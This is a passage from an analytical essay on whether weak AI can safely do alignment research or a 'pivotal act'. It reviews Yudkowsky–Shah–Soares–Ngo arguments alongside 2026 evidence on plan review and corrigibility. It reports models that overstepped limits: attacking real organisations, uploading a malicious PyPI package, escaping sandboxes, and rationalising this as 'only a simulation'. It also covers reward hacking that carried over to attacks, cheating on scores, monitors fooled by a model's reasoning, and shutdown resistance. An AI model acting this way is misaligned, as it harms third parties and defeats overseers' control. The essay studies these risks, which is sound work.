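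Research inside AI companies shows a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for running finished models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes data from January to August showing that agents did more work at every stage of research but still rarely did high-level planning.

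A success rate of 46% is very useful with a person checking and much less so without one. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and each depends on the last, an unsupervised agent finishes it correctly 0.46⁵, or about 2%, of the time. If someone can recognise each failure and order another attempt, the project takes about eleven attempts on average and gets done. (Both figures assume that the attempts are independent.)

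Alignment research often lacks anyone who can reliably judge the work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that people judge badly, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future AI. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had benchmarks, which makes their task unusually crisp. Making the final judgement that a new AI is safe to use is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that AIs doing the research could get it disastrously wrong even if they were honest.

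One way to overestimate an AI's safety is to count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose ten tests each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption and would pass anything, that chance is at least 5%. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

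### Whether gradual gains count against the claim

These results don't refute Yudkowsky's claim that no weak AI could do something pivotal, since nobody thinks that making a small model less sycophantic will stop a careless company from building a dangerous AI. They also don't show that the tricks he was sceptical about will be enough. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training the careful operator's AI would undergo.

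These results do count against a stronger view that Yudkowsky has sometimes expressed. He told Shah that AI systems that do alignment research better than people are dangerous because of the power of the work itself, and that asking for safe ones was like asking for "nonwet water". On some measurable problems, agents now produce better methods than experienced researchers could in a day. The worst behaviour that the monitors confirmed was cheating, which occurred in 2.4% of attempts and mostly involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that this isn't the research he meant, but then the danger begins with more powerful work than "alignment research" suggested.

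The gains matter more if they accumulate. Yudkowsky's claim is about a single large act by a single system, but supporters of automated research imagine each generation of AI helping to align the next, slightly stronger one. If that worked, people could build an AI capable of a pivotal act without needing a weak one to perform it. Shah expects AI reasoning to deepen gradually, which would suit this plan, and he thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change. If the change is sharp, experience with earlier generations might be of little use at the one step where failure is fatal.

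The plan also has to succeed before the other research that AI speeds up produces dangerous AI. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at the old pace and dangerous AI is five years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes five years and the danger arrives in two and a half, so alignment still comes too late. To be ready in time, alignment would have to speed up more than twice as much as capabilities. Chen and colleagues fear that capabilities will speed up more, because capabilities research gets clearer feedback. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was worried enough about the general acceleration to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

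Anyone relying on weak AI must also be able to tell when it has stopped being weak. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

For the careful operator, alignment research still has one advantage over the scanner: it could produce Shah's readable version of a network, which the operator lacks. A separate, weaker AI might write this translation, much as Sonnet 5 worked on Opus 4.8, and people could test it by using it to predict what the stronger AI would do next. If the translation passed, the operator could use it to learn the AI's preferences before deciding about the pivotal act.

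## Can people judge the AI's plan by examining it?

Until someone can produce a readable version of the network, the operator has to judge the AI by its output. Soares thinks this would fail for a pivotal act, for two reasons.

### Unreadable instructions and branching plans

He imagines a plan that is one enormous string of bits for controlling the AI's machinery. People decode it and find instructions for making long strands of DNA. The DNA supposedly codes for a protein factory, which can then build a general-purpose factory for molecular machines. The reviewers could read every letter of the DNA and still not know whether it does this. Confirming that it does nothing else would be harder still, because one successful demonstration could show that the factory works but not that it has no other function.

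Yudkowsky similarly imagines megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators that put trillions of atoms in place. Shakespeare's complete works come to about five megabytes, so a team could read that much text in a few weeks. Reading it wouldn't help them much in judging the plan, because what each instruction does depends on the atoms already in place.

Soares's other reason is that a real plan branches depending on what the AI learns. An AI that doesn't yet know how to build molecular machines can't list all the steps. If it were honest, it would propose to set up a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results, build a protein factory and go on from there. People who approve that outline have approved almost nothing that matters, because the AI will choose the dangerous details later. They still have to trust how it thinks and what it considers good, which reviewing its output was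 supposed to make unnecessary.

This second argument is weaker than it looks. A plan with twenty either-or decisions has about a million (2²⁰) complete versions, but the operator only has to review the decisions that come up.

Branching therefore makes review slow but not impossible. If each review takes two weeks, twenty of them take forty weeks, and an operator with an eleven-week lead would finish only five. For a slow job like the scanner, the obstacle is time, but nobody could pause for review while machines are melting GPUs and the owners are fighting back. At every stop, reviewers also need to be able to understand the decision, which is the same problem as with the DNA.

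### An AI that only proposes

Ngo suggested building a general AI that proposes plans for a goal people choose and leaves people to carry them out. Shah counts this among his partial measures for raising the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly. An AI that acts for itself needs only a lethal plan that works, but one that only proposes plans also needs the plan to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't realize it is lethal.

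In the log of his discussion with Yudkowsky, Shah drafted a summary of Yudkowsky's view. It said that having an AI propose plans might be an improvement, but not a big one, because people can die from a plan they don't understand, and the danger lies in the misaligned search that produced it. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that it is no significant improvement if the plans are meant to be powerful enough to save the world. Plans too weak to do anything beyond human ability would be safe, he said, but the AI would then be useless. Two months earlier, he had told Ngo that every output of an AI affects the world, even if the comments in its code describe the work as solving intellectual problems.

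Ngo also doesn't assume a plan is safe just because humans carry it out. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he was arguing about what an AI would want, and he later told Shah that plenty of people would willingly use AI for things that could destroy the world.

Review can go wrong even when the AI has no wish to harm anyone. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans and submits the one that reviewers will like best. Their approval of a plan is its real quality plus their error:

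approval = quality + error

If quality and the errors follow independent bell curves centered on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and *s*, the winning plan's real quality is on average its approval divided by 1 + *s*².

| Typical error, *s* | Approval of the winning plan | Its real quality | How often two such reviewers agree on the better of two plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 96% |
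| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 67% |
| 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 53% |

With poor reviewers, the winning plan looks three times as good as the best plan that good reviewers would find, and is less than a third as good. Nearly all its appeal comes from their mistakes. Medical AI offers a real example of approval and safety coming apart. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a comparison of AI models on clinical questions, some of the models that people liked best in blind comparisons had substantial rates of safety failure. (Not every model faced the same cases, so this isn't a safety ranking.)

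In the table, the reviewers' errors are random, but an AI with a purpose of its own would look for them. Suppose the reviewers would approve 1,000 different scanner designs, five of which secretly serve the AI's purpose at people's expense. An AI with no such purpose, picking at random, would submit one of those five 0.5% of the time. An AI with that purpose would do so every time, if it could tell which five they were. Shah hopes that it couldn't, or that no such design would get past the reviewers. How reasonable this is depends on the size of the reviewers' errors, which varies enormously with what they have to review.

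Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky considers science more dangerous than proving theorems because people have to judge scientific results, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor, and added that science involves making up hypotheses about the real world and often planning experiments.

### A proof that nobody had to take on trust

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Formal proofs extend this to hard mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps.

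The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far such checking can go. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the statement was the right one, that the 17 million lines compiled, and that they gave a valid proof of that exact statement. To guard against a hostile author, they ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

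People had hardly begun to understand the proof by then. Two days after the proof's release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide that still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove. Output review worked as its supporters would want, even though the reviewers knew nothing about Claude's motives and little about the ideas in the proof.

People did have to judge what the theorem meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, has a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert would spot this quickly, but such errors are much harder to spot when a theorem's statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. The statement in a recent formal proof of the classification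 of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600. Readers can also wrongly assume that the Lean code released with a paper covers its main theorem. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority, although he does believe such results. The objection is fair, but the authority lies in independent checking programs and a statement that experts can read, not in the AI that wrote the proof.

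### A protein that has to work in a dish

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described small proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed to bind to chosen targets, such as molecules involved in inflammation. The company Onava made 322 of them and found that 35, or 10.9%, bound to their targets. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 successes for one target and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the other four.

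Specialised software had already helped to select these candidates, and about nine in ten still failed, so examining the designs on a computer was a poor guide to which ones would bind. Laboratory tests then showed which ones did, so nobody had to trust GPT-6.2 about binding. A success rate of 11% is usable when failures do little harm and people can recognise them.

A protein that binds to its target still has to be tested for whether it sticks to other things, stays stable, has the intended effect in the body and is safe, as oaoage points out. Human DNA has roughly 20,000 genes for making proteins. If a design had a one-in-10,000 chance (an invented figure) of interfering harmfully with each of the corresponding proteins, the chance that it interfered with none would be 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. Drug developers deal with this risk by testing for many effects in stages and stopping when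 something goes wrong.

The DNA in Soares's example would belong in this category at best. A laboratory could show that the DNA builds the promised factory, but a designer could hide a second function by making it switch on only at a temperature, or after a delay, that the tests didn't include.

### Choosing between research proposals

No machine or lab test can determine which of two ideas for alignment research is better, so people have to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well they do this with research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, which made it a direct test of people reviewing an AI's plans. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

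Researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions, which is about chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons. Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark of 92 pairs from these confident judgements, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that experts agree with the benchmark's answers on these relatively clear cases 77% of the time.

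The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and all the others were within the range of chance. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,099 real research proposals and found that they were persistently too optimistic about whether the methods were sound. An operator who used such models as reviewers would get too many approvals.

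These agreement rates fit the table above well. Two reviewers would agree 53% of the time if their errors were about three times as large as the real differences between plans, and 67% if the errors and differences were about equal. The fit is rough because the samples are small and the confident judgements may concern easier pairs. It may also make the reviewers look more accurate than they are, since people who share a mistaken assumption will agree and still be wrong.

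A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers took only about ten minutes per proposal, too little to form a considered opinion. Someone reviewing a pivotal act would presumably take months. More time would reduce misreadings, which the discussions showed were one cause of disagreement. It would help less with disagreements about whether a technique will work, because people usually settle those by trying the technique.

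### Where a pivotal act would fall

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would immediately turn to a pivotal act that needed only a machine-readable proof. Without such a theorem, a real pivotal act would be harder to check than the Riemann hypothesis.

People can test whether the scanner records 99% of the connections in a mouse's brain, much as they test whether a protein binds. But assessing whether an uploaded researcher still has good judgement is more like assessing a research proposal. Chip-destroying machines would be harder to judge, since no sealed test could show how they would spread. A new theory of alignment would be about as hard to judge as the proposals in *TASTE*, unless it came with a proof or a measurable result.

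Defending the world's computers is the large task with the best chance of being made easier to check. An AI could rewrite a vulnerable program and supply a formal proof that the new version meets its specification. Two of the Lean checkers already have such proofs. People would then have to trust the specification but not the AI. But specifications can omit things, just as the false version of Fermat's theorem overlooked zero, and a proof about a program doesn't stop anyone from bribing the person who runs it. Secure software also wouldn't stop a careless company from training a dangerous AI on its own machines.

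For physical tasks, the operator could ask for a finished design and keep the AI out of the experiments. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that only interprets data collected without it may be less dangerous than one doing active science, though he knows of no pivotal act for which such an AI would be enough. The operator would also have far fewer branches of the plan to review, but people would have to run the experiments, which takes longer.

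Having the AI consider fewer plans reduces the error in the winning plan's approval, but it also makes the plan less useful in about the same proportion. In the example with the poorest reviewers, when the AI considers 10 plans instead of 1,000, the part of the winning plan's approval that is due to error falls from 9.2 to 4.4, and the plan's real quality falls from 1.0 to 0.5. A search weak enough to be harmless would therefore produce a plan nearly as useless as Yudkowsky's rock.

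Better reviewers would help without this drawback. The operator could act only on plans that several independent experts were strongly confident about after discussion, though *TASTE* suggests this would mean rejecting most plans. A second AI could also look for flaws. Its general opinion may be worth little, but a specific flaw can be easy to check once pointed out, as with 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The operator would therefore have to trust this critic only when it found nothing. If the scanner passed every test and the critic found no flaws, the operator still wouldn't know whether the design did anything besides scan, and would have to rely on the AI's record with the worm and the mouse.

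## Does good behaviour in training carry over to the real act?

That record matters only if whatever kept the AI well behaved with the worm and the mouse still works during the real act. Yudkowsky expects an AI's skill to carry over from safe tasks to dangerous ones, but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah isn't convinced. They had almost no evidence when they argued about it in 2021, but now there is some.

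### Nobody left to score the attempt

Yudkowsky argues in Shah and Yudkowsky that an AI can't be trained to build safe nanomachines by letting it build a billion of them, marking the lethal ones as bad and adjusting the AI accordingly. He says the first attempt by a capable AI with the wrong aims would kill the people who were going to do the marking. Even if they survived, they might not be able to tell good attempts from bad ones.

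Trainers have to use weak-safe tasks, which are harmless and easy to score. The AI must then generalise from those tasks to a pivotal act it has never practised. Yudkowsky says this is very different from going from Super Mario Bros. to Metroid, another game of running and jumping. The dangerous situations differ from the safe ones in ways that the safe ones never differed from each other.

The agent at the junction had only ever found the door on its right, and it needed just one rewarded left turn to start correcting its habit. With a pivotal act, the first case that differs from training is the act itself, so the outcome is decided before the AI can correct its habit.

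Some of the differences between training and the real act would be inside the AI. While the AI is still fairly weak, training adjusts whatever makes it accept correction to fit the thoughts it has at that stage. An AI designing molecular machines has thoughts that the weaker system never had, and nobody has checked whether the earlier adjustment still affects them.

Yudkowsky accepts that some abilities can carry over to unfamiliar situations, since people evolved on the savannah and still managed to work in the vacuum of space. His worry begins with how well ability spreads. In his example, a system has to predict the Goombas, the small enemies that walk towards the player, to win at Super Mario Bros., and it may have to predict people to win at StarCraft, a strategy game. If the same system has also read much of the internet, it may notice that people affect its real-world tasks and start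 planning around them as it once planned around Goombas, even if nobody has rewarded it for manipulating anyone.

### The laser and the fog

In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares uses a laser analogy to explain why corrigibility should carry over less well than ability. He compares a plan that changes the course of history to a beam that has to hit a small, distant target. Nobody can list beforehand all the fog and mirrors that will get in the way, so a plan that works must keep refocusing and redirecting the beam. But shutting the AI down also scatters the beam, and changing its aims puts a mirror in its path. The operator wants a plan that corrects for every disturbance except those that people cause on purpose.

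Yudkowsky later gave Shah a more literal version, in which a planner has to get a laser beam from one point to another without fog scattering it. The same search that finds a way through fog also finds that stopping people from filling the room with fog would help.

Suppose the beam gets through 95% of the time in clear air and never in fog, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch on a fog machine. The chance of success is 0.8 × 95%, or 76%. Locking the door brings it back to 95%, so a planner that picks the option most likely to work will lock the door, even if it has no dislike of people or fear of interference. The trainers could penalise locked doors, but unplugging the machine also gives 95%, and so does talking its owner out of using it. They would have to get the planner to accept a chance of success 19 percentage points lower in this case while it went on removing every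 other obstacle.

MIRI looked for a scoring rule that would make an AI allow people to shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. If an AI gets 10 points for a finished scanner and 4 for being off, it will try to stop people from switching it off, but if it gets 12 for being off, it will try to have itself switched off. Soares says the researchers hoped to show that the conflict between corrigibility and effective planning was superficial, but failed. Some of their attempts produced an AI that would persuade people to shut it down whenever things were going badly, while others produced one that would bet at absurd odds that it wouldn't be shut down.

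Soares thinks training corrects bad planning more reliably than bad values. For example, a plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, wastes an orange. Training on almost any hard task removes that kind of waste, but most tasks don't teach an AI what people value.

Shah raised a design, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, that shows how an AI could have an excellent early record without being corrigible. The AI starts out unsure what is valuable and learns it by watching people. At first, it asks questions and is careful about anything irreversible. Yudkowsky remarked that he would do the same if he woke up in an alien world, and that he isn't corrigible. Once the AI has learned all it can from people, it stops taking corrections. Shah replied that by then it might have learned what they actually want, which would be fine. Yudkowsky answered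 that nobody knows what starting assumptions would lead it to learn that.

The laser argument gives good reason to expect that a strong planner would resist interference if nothing in its aims weighed against doing so. It is weaker evidence about which aims training produces. MIRI's failed attempts are evidence that corrigibility is hard to write down as a rule for scoring outcomes, but today's developers don't write such a rule. They train the AI on examples and hope it picks up the idea, which could work better or worse than writing a rule.

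### Possible failure and likely failure

Shah doesn't think the gap between the training tasks and a pivotal act is strong evidence for either safety or disaster. He repeatedly agreed that each problem would need a solution if people wanted a guarantee, but he didn't see how it followed that they would almost certainly die without a solution.

He also questioned the idea that training has little to do with human values. Internet text contains a lot about what people care about, so a system that learns to predict it must learn a lot about those values, and scores from human judges are already fairly close to them.

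Ngo had made a related suggestion that an AI rewarded for obedience might develop an urge to obey about as strong as people's urge to survive. Yudkowsky asked if he meant as strong as people's urge to maximise their genetic fitness. Evolution selected only for genetic fitness, yet people invented contraception. Ngo pointed out that our ancestors couldn't have understood genetic fitness, so it makes sense that evolution didn't give them the goal of maximising it. This is a real difference from AI training, because a language model has a concept of obedience before anyone rewards it for obeying. However, it could have that concept without caring about obedience.

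Yudkowsky thinks Shah's even-handedness is a mistake. He argues that when engineers are wrong about a rocket, it blows up rather than working better than they expected, because the forces are large compared with the strength of the materials and nearly every error makes things worse. This is a fair warning to anyone who treats "we don't know" as 50%. But rocket engineers know the forces are large because they can measure them. Yudkowsky and Shah disagree about whether an AI's planning strains against its training in the same way.

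They also differed over how much anyone can learn from weaker systems. Shah could think of three reasons why good behaviour in a weak AI might mean almost nothing: the AI might not yet be generally intelligent, it might be biding its time, or progress might be so fast that people barely get to study the last safe systems. Yudkowsky's answer was milder. He said the researchers who hoped to make great progress towards AI in one summer at Dartmouth in the 1950s did learn from their failure, but they learned that the problem was hard, not how to build AGI the next year. The operator's case is different because the operator has a long list of successes.

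### What a clean record can prove

Suppose every trial has the same chance *p* of going wrong, and the trials are independent. The chance of *N* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Any failure rate above this limit would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

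| Clean trials | What they might be | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One worm and one mouse | 78% |
| 77 | One a day for eleven weeks | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | A long test programme | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | What Compton's limit would require | 0.0003% |

The worm and the mouse are weak evidence by themselves. A thousand clean trials are much stronger evidence, but the 0.3% limit applies only to one more trial of the same kind. If the human scanner takes a thousand steps, each as risky as a trial, the same record is compatible with a 95% chance that at least one step goes wrong. To lower the limit to Compton's three in a million, the operator would need a million clean trials, each resembling the real act.

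This resemblance matters far more than the number of trials. Suppose that before testing, the operator gives a 60% chance that the AI is reliable, a 30% chance that it is clumsy and fails one trial in a hundred, and a 10% chance that it behaves perfectly in trials and badly in the real act. A clumsy AI would have only about a one-in-23,000 chance of completing a thousand trials without a failure, so a clean record all but rules it out. The chance that the AI is reliable rises to 86%, but the chance that it behaves well only in trials also rises, from 10% to 14%, and another million clean trials wouldn't lower it.

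Such an AI might be scheming, in which case the operator also needs it to be unable to tell trials from the real act. But it could also behave badly in the real act without scheming, if its good behaviour depends on something that was true in every trial and is false in the real act, such as the door being on the right.

### When the exercise was real

In 2026 several AI models went through something like this by accident. Anthropic examined the cases that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All of them came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In seven runs, four Claude models attacked systems belonging to real organisations.

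Ngo once proposed an AI that makes plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky thought this might be slightly safer, but said that if someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical, it would become the dangerous planner without any change inside it. The misconfigured exercise came close to presenting the real world as a hypothetical.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. By its 30th action, it had found login details that got it onto the internet. It then decided to put a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most people install Python software, because a user in the fictional company was supposed to install a package of that name. It wrote that doing this on the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that this was probably a simulation. More than a thousand actions later, after looking for email accounts, a phone number and money,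 it uploaded the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's live database.

Anthropic's first account of these events, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them mostly as operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. By September the company no longer trusted that explanation. It had shown each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of cases.

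The investigators also replayed the run from chosen points with the evidence altered. In replays from just before the decision to upload the package, the model said its target might be real 11% of the time, and 88% of the time when the signs of reality were stronger. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. When they added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

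Another test measured how long an instruction keeps working. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had done one turn of work since, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. These percentages are all multiples of five, so each may come from only about twenty replays. But the drop is large, and the human scanner would take far more than three turns.

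A monitor wouldn't necessarily have helped. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, would have flagged about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the talk of a simulation was persuasive. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The AI and the monitor made the same mistake, so their errors were far from independent. (Anthropic has since built monitors that block actions as they happen, and these caught the behaviour reliably.)

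The incidents partly bear out Yudkowsky's prediction. The models' hacking skill worked as well on the real internet as it had in exercises, but their restraint worked less well. Still, none of them seems to have had any goal beyond finishing the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company and assumed the company had agreed to take part. In replays, adding proof that the company was genuine made no difference. Adding a notice to the company's system that forbade access cut how often the model continued from 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its practice target and tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work.

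These look more like bad judgements about the situation than signs of a hidden purpose. Shah could reasonably point to how well the models responded to a plain instruction. But somebody has to know when to give one, and here nobody knew that the exercise was real. This kind of behaviour can also occur without a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet and it again took unauthorised actions there.

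### One in 69 million, or four in five

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and internal use, and found no other incident as bad. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate that might make an operator feel very safe.

Anthropic then built simulated copies of the dangerous situation, in which a model could complete the exercise only by going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. The automated tester was set up to provoke bad behaviour, so the true rate of such accidents could be much lower. Still, the gap is enormous, mainly because hardly any of the 481 million transcripts put a model in that position. Tests before release hadn't done so either, since none combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with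 a task that had no permitted solution.

Newer models did better. Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Models were also given ordinary software tasks that they couldn't finish without leaving their sandbox, the closed environment they are supposed to stay in. Mythos 5 tried to get out 59% of the time, Opus 5 15% and Mythos 5.1 never.

Averages like these hide how much the results depend on the details. When Anthropic put Opus 5 into the Mythos 5 incident just before the decision to upload the package, Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time. When put into another incident, just before the point where a different model had started attacking neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost never declined. Both incidents were hacking exercises from the same supplier, yet anyone who had seen only the first result would have been badly wrong about the second.

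The improvement is also hard to interpret because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back in the real world, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. A simulated test can't easily distinguish these possibilities, and a test on real systems would harm somebody if it went badly. Yudkowsky's problem about scoring a failed pivotal act therefore already exists in a mild form.

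### Bad habits and good ones both spread

Reinforcement learning can teach a model more than its trainers intended. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks where it could get a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. It then put this version in a simplified copy of an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The cheating version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models in the comparison did so in any run.

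This is strong evidence that a habit from training can appear in a quite different setting, because the extra training is the only known difference between the ordinary Opus 4.8 and the other version. The zeros are less informative. The uncertainty on the 38% figure, from about 26% to 52%, suggests around fifty runs per model, and a model that never failed in fifty runs could still have a failure rate of up to 6%.

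Anthropic suspects reward hacking also explains much of the difference between Mythos 5 and later models, but hasn't confirmed it. When it searched Mythos 5's training, it found the excuse from the PyPI incident. In about one training episode in 4,000, the model did something reckless or dishonest on a mock website and justified it by saying the site wasn't real. In one case it paid with a colleague's card. Some of these tasks were broken and couldn't be finished properly. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, which suggests the rewards weren't consistently encouraging it.

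In training, though, the excuse that a task is only a simulation was true. Many of Anthropic's training tasks are simulations, and the company thinks this may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Any operator who trains an AI on safe tasks runs this risk, because the tasks are safe only because nothing in them is real, and an AI can learn to expect the same of other tasks.

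Restraint learned in training also spreads to situations outside it. Anthropic deliberately makes some training tasks impossible and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. To measure the effect, it continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with more of these tasks. It then scored how far the model bent its reasoning to justify doing what it shouldn't, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, in twelve scenarios kept out of training. The half-trained model averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks about 2.8. Opus 5 improved from 4.4 to 1.7 over its own training, before anyone at Anthropic was tracking this fault closely.

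Shah would hope for this result, and it is surprising given Yudkowsky's argument, at least at this level of ability. The better behaviour carried over to scenarios that were new to the models, but only partly, and those scenarios were much closer to the training tasks than a pivotal act would be.

Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and one without, and it released the one without, which was the worse behaved of the two. That version had done slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no bigger than the company usually saw between training runs, and staff found the version much more pleasant to use. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. An operator choosing between two versions of an AI for a pivotal act would have similar test scores to go on, and could easily make the same choice.

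## Does the operator need to know where the AI's preferences are?

Test scores are a poor guide to which of two versions has better preferences, so an operator would want to look at the preferences themselves. That was easy with the agent at the junction, whose preferences were two labelled numbers. Soares doubts that the first powerful AIs will contain anything so easy to read.

### Whether there is anything to find

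In MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable…”*, Soares says he expects the first minds people build to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", a pile of makeshift parts with no separate goal for the rest of the system to serve. What such an AI ends up doing will depend on how it reflects on the conflicts between those parts and settles them over time. He does not mean, as some people have thought, that every AI has a "goal slot" holding its one objective and that the central problem is getting the right objective into it.

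Suppose an AI has three equally strong drives, each of which ranks three aims for its work on the scanner: speed, openness with the operator, and precision. Under the first drive, the order is speed, openness, precision. Under the second, it is openness, precision, speed, and under the third, precision, speed, openness. Speed then ranks above openness under two of the three drives, openness above precision under two, and precision above speed under two. If the AI compares two aims and then compares the winner with the third, the final choice depends on which two it compares first.

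| Aims compared first | Winner | Aim it settles on |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and openness | Speed | Precision |
| Openness and precision | Openness | Speed |
| Precision and speed | Precision | Openness |

Someone who had read all three drives perfectly still couldn't say which aim would win.

Soares also thinks that by the time an AI is fully superintelligent, it will have resolved most of its internal conflicts, will act as if it had one particular goal, and won't let anyone change that goal. The operator therefore never gets a good moment to intervene, because the AI has no clear goal while people can still modify it. Soares thinks people are very unlikely to build a mind with a stable goal slot unless they deliberately look for designs they can read and aim.

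He wrote this to clear up a misunderstanding and says he isn't arguing for the view there, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the view. But he does illustrate the gap he has in mind with a puzzle MIRI has long used, which is how to build an AI that purely pursues diamonds. People often answer with training schemes that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. The careful operator's training may likewise make an AI care only a little about scanners in some contexts.

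If Soares is right, the operator can't check the AI's preferences against the instructions, correct them directly, or tell whether they have changed since the last trial. The worm and mouse trials could both go well, and the AI could still settle one of its conflicts a week later.

This matters less for a short job. An AI that needs three weeks to design the scanner may not settle its preferences in that time, and tangled drives seem unlikely to produce a long, consistent plot. Soares would answer that original research requires reflection. He also expects that any AI able to force the future into a narrow range of outcomes will mostly act as if it had an objective, even while its internal workings are still disorganized.

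The operator may not need to know where the AI's preferences are, though. A reliable sign anywhere in the network is enough to notice that something is wrong, and to retrain the AI, the operator needs to know which behaviour to reward. The location is necessary only for editing the preferences by hand.

### A warning without a remedy

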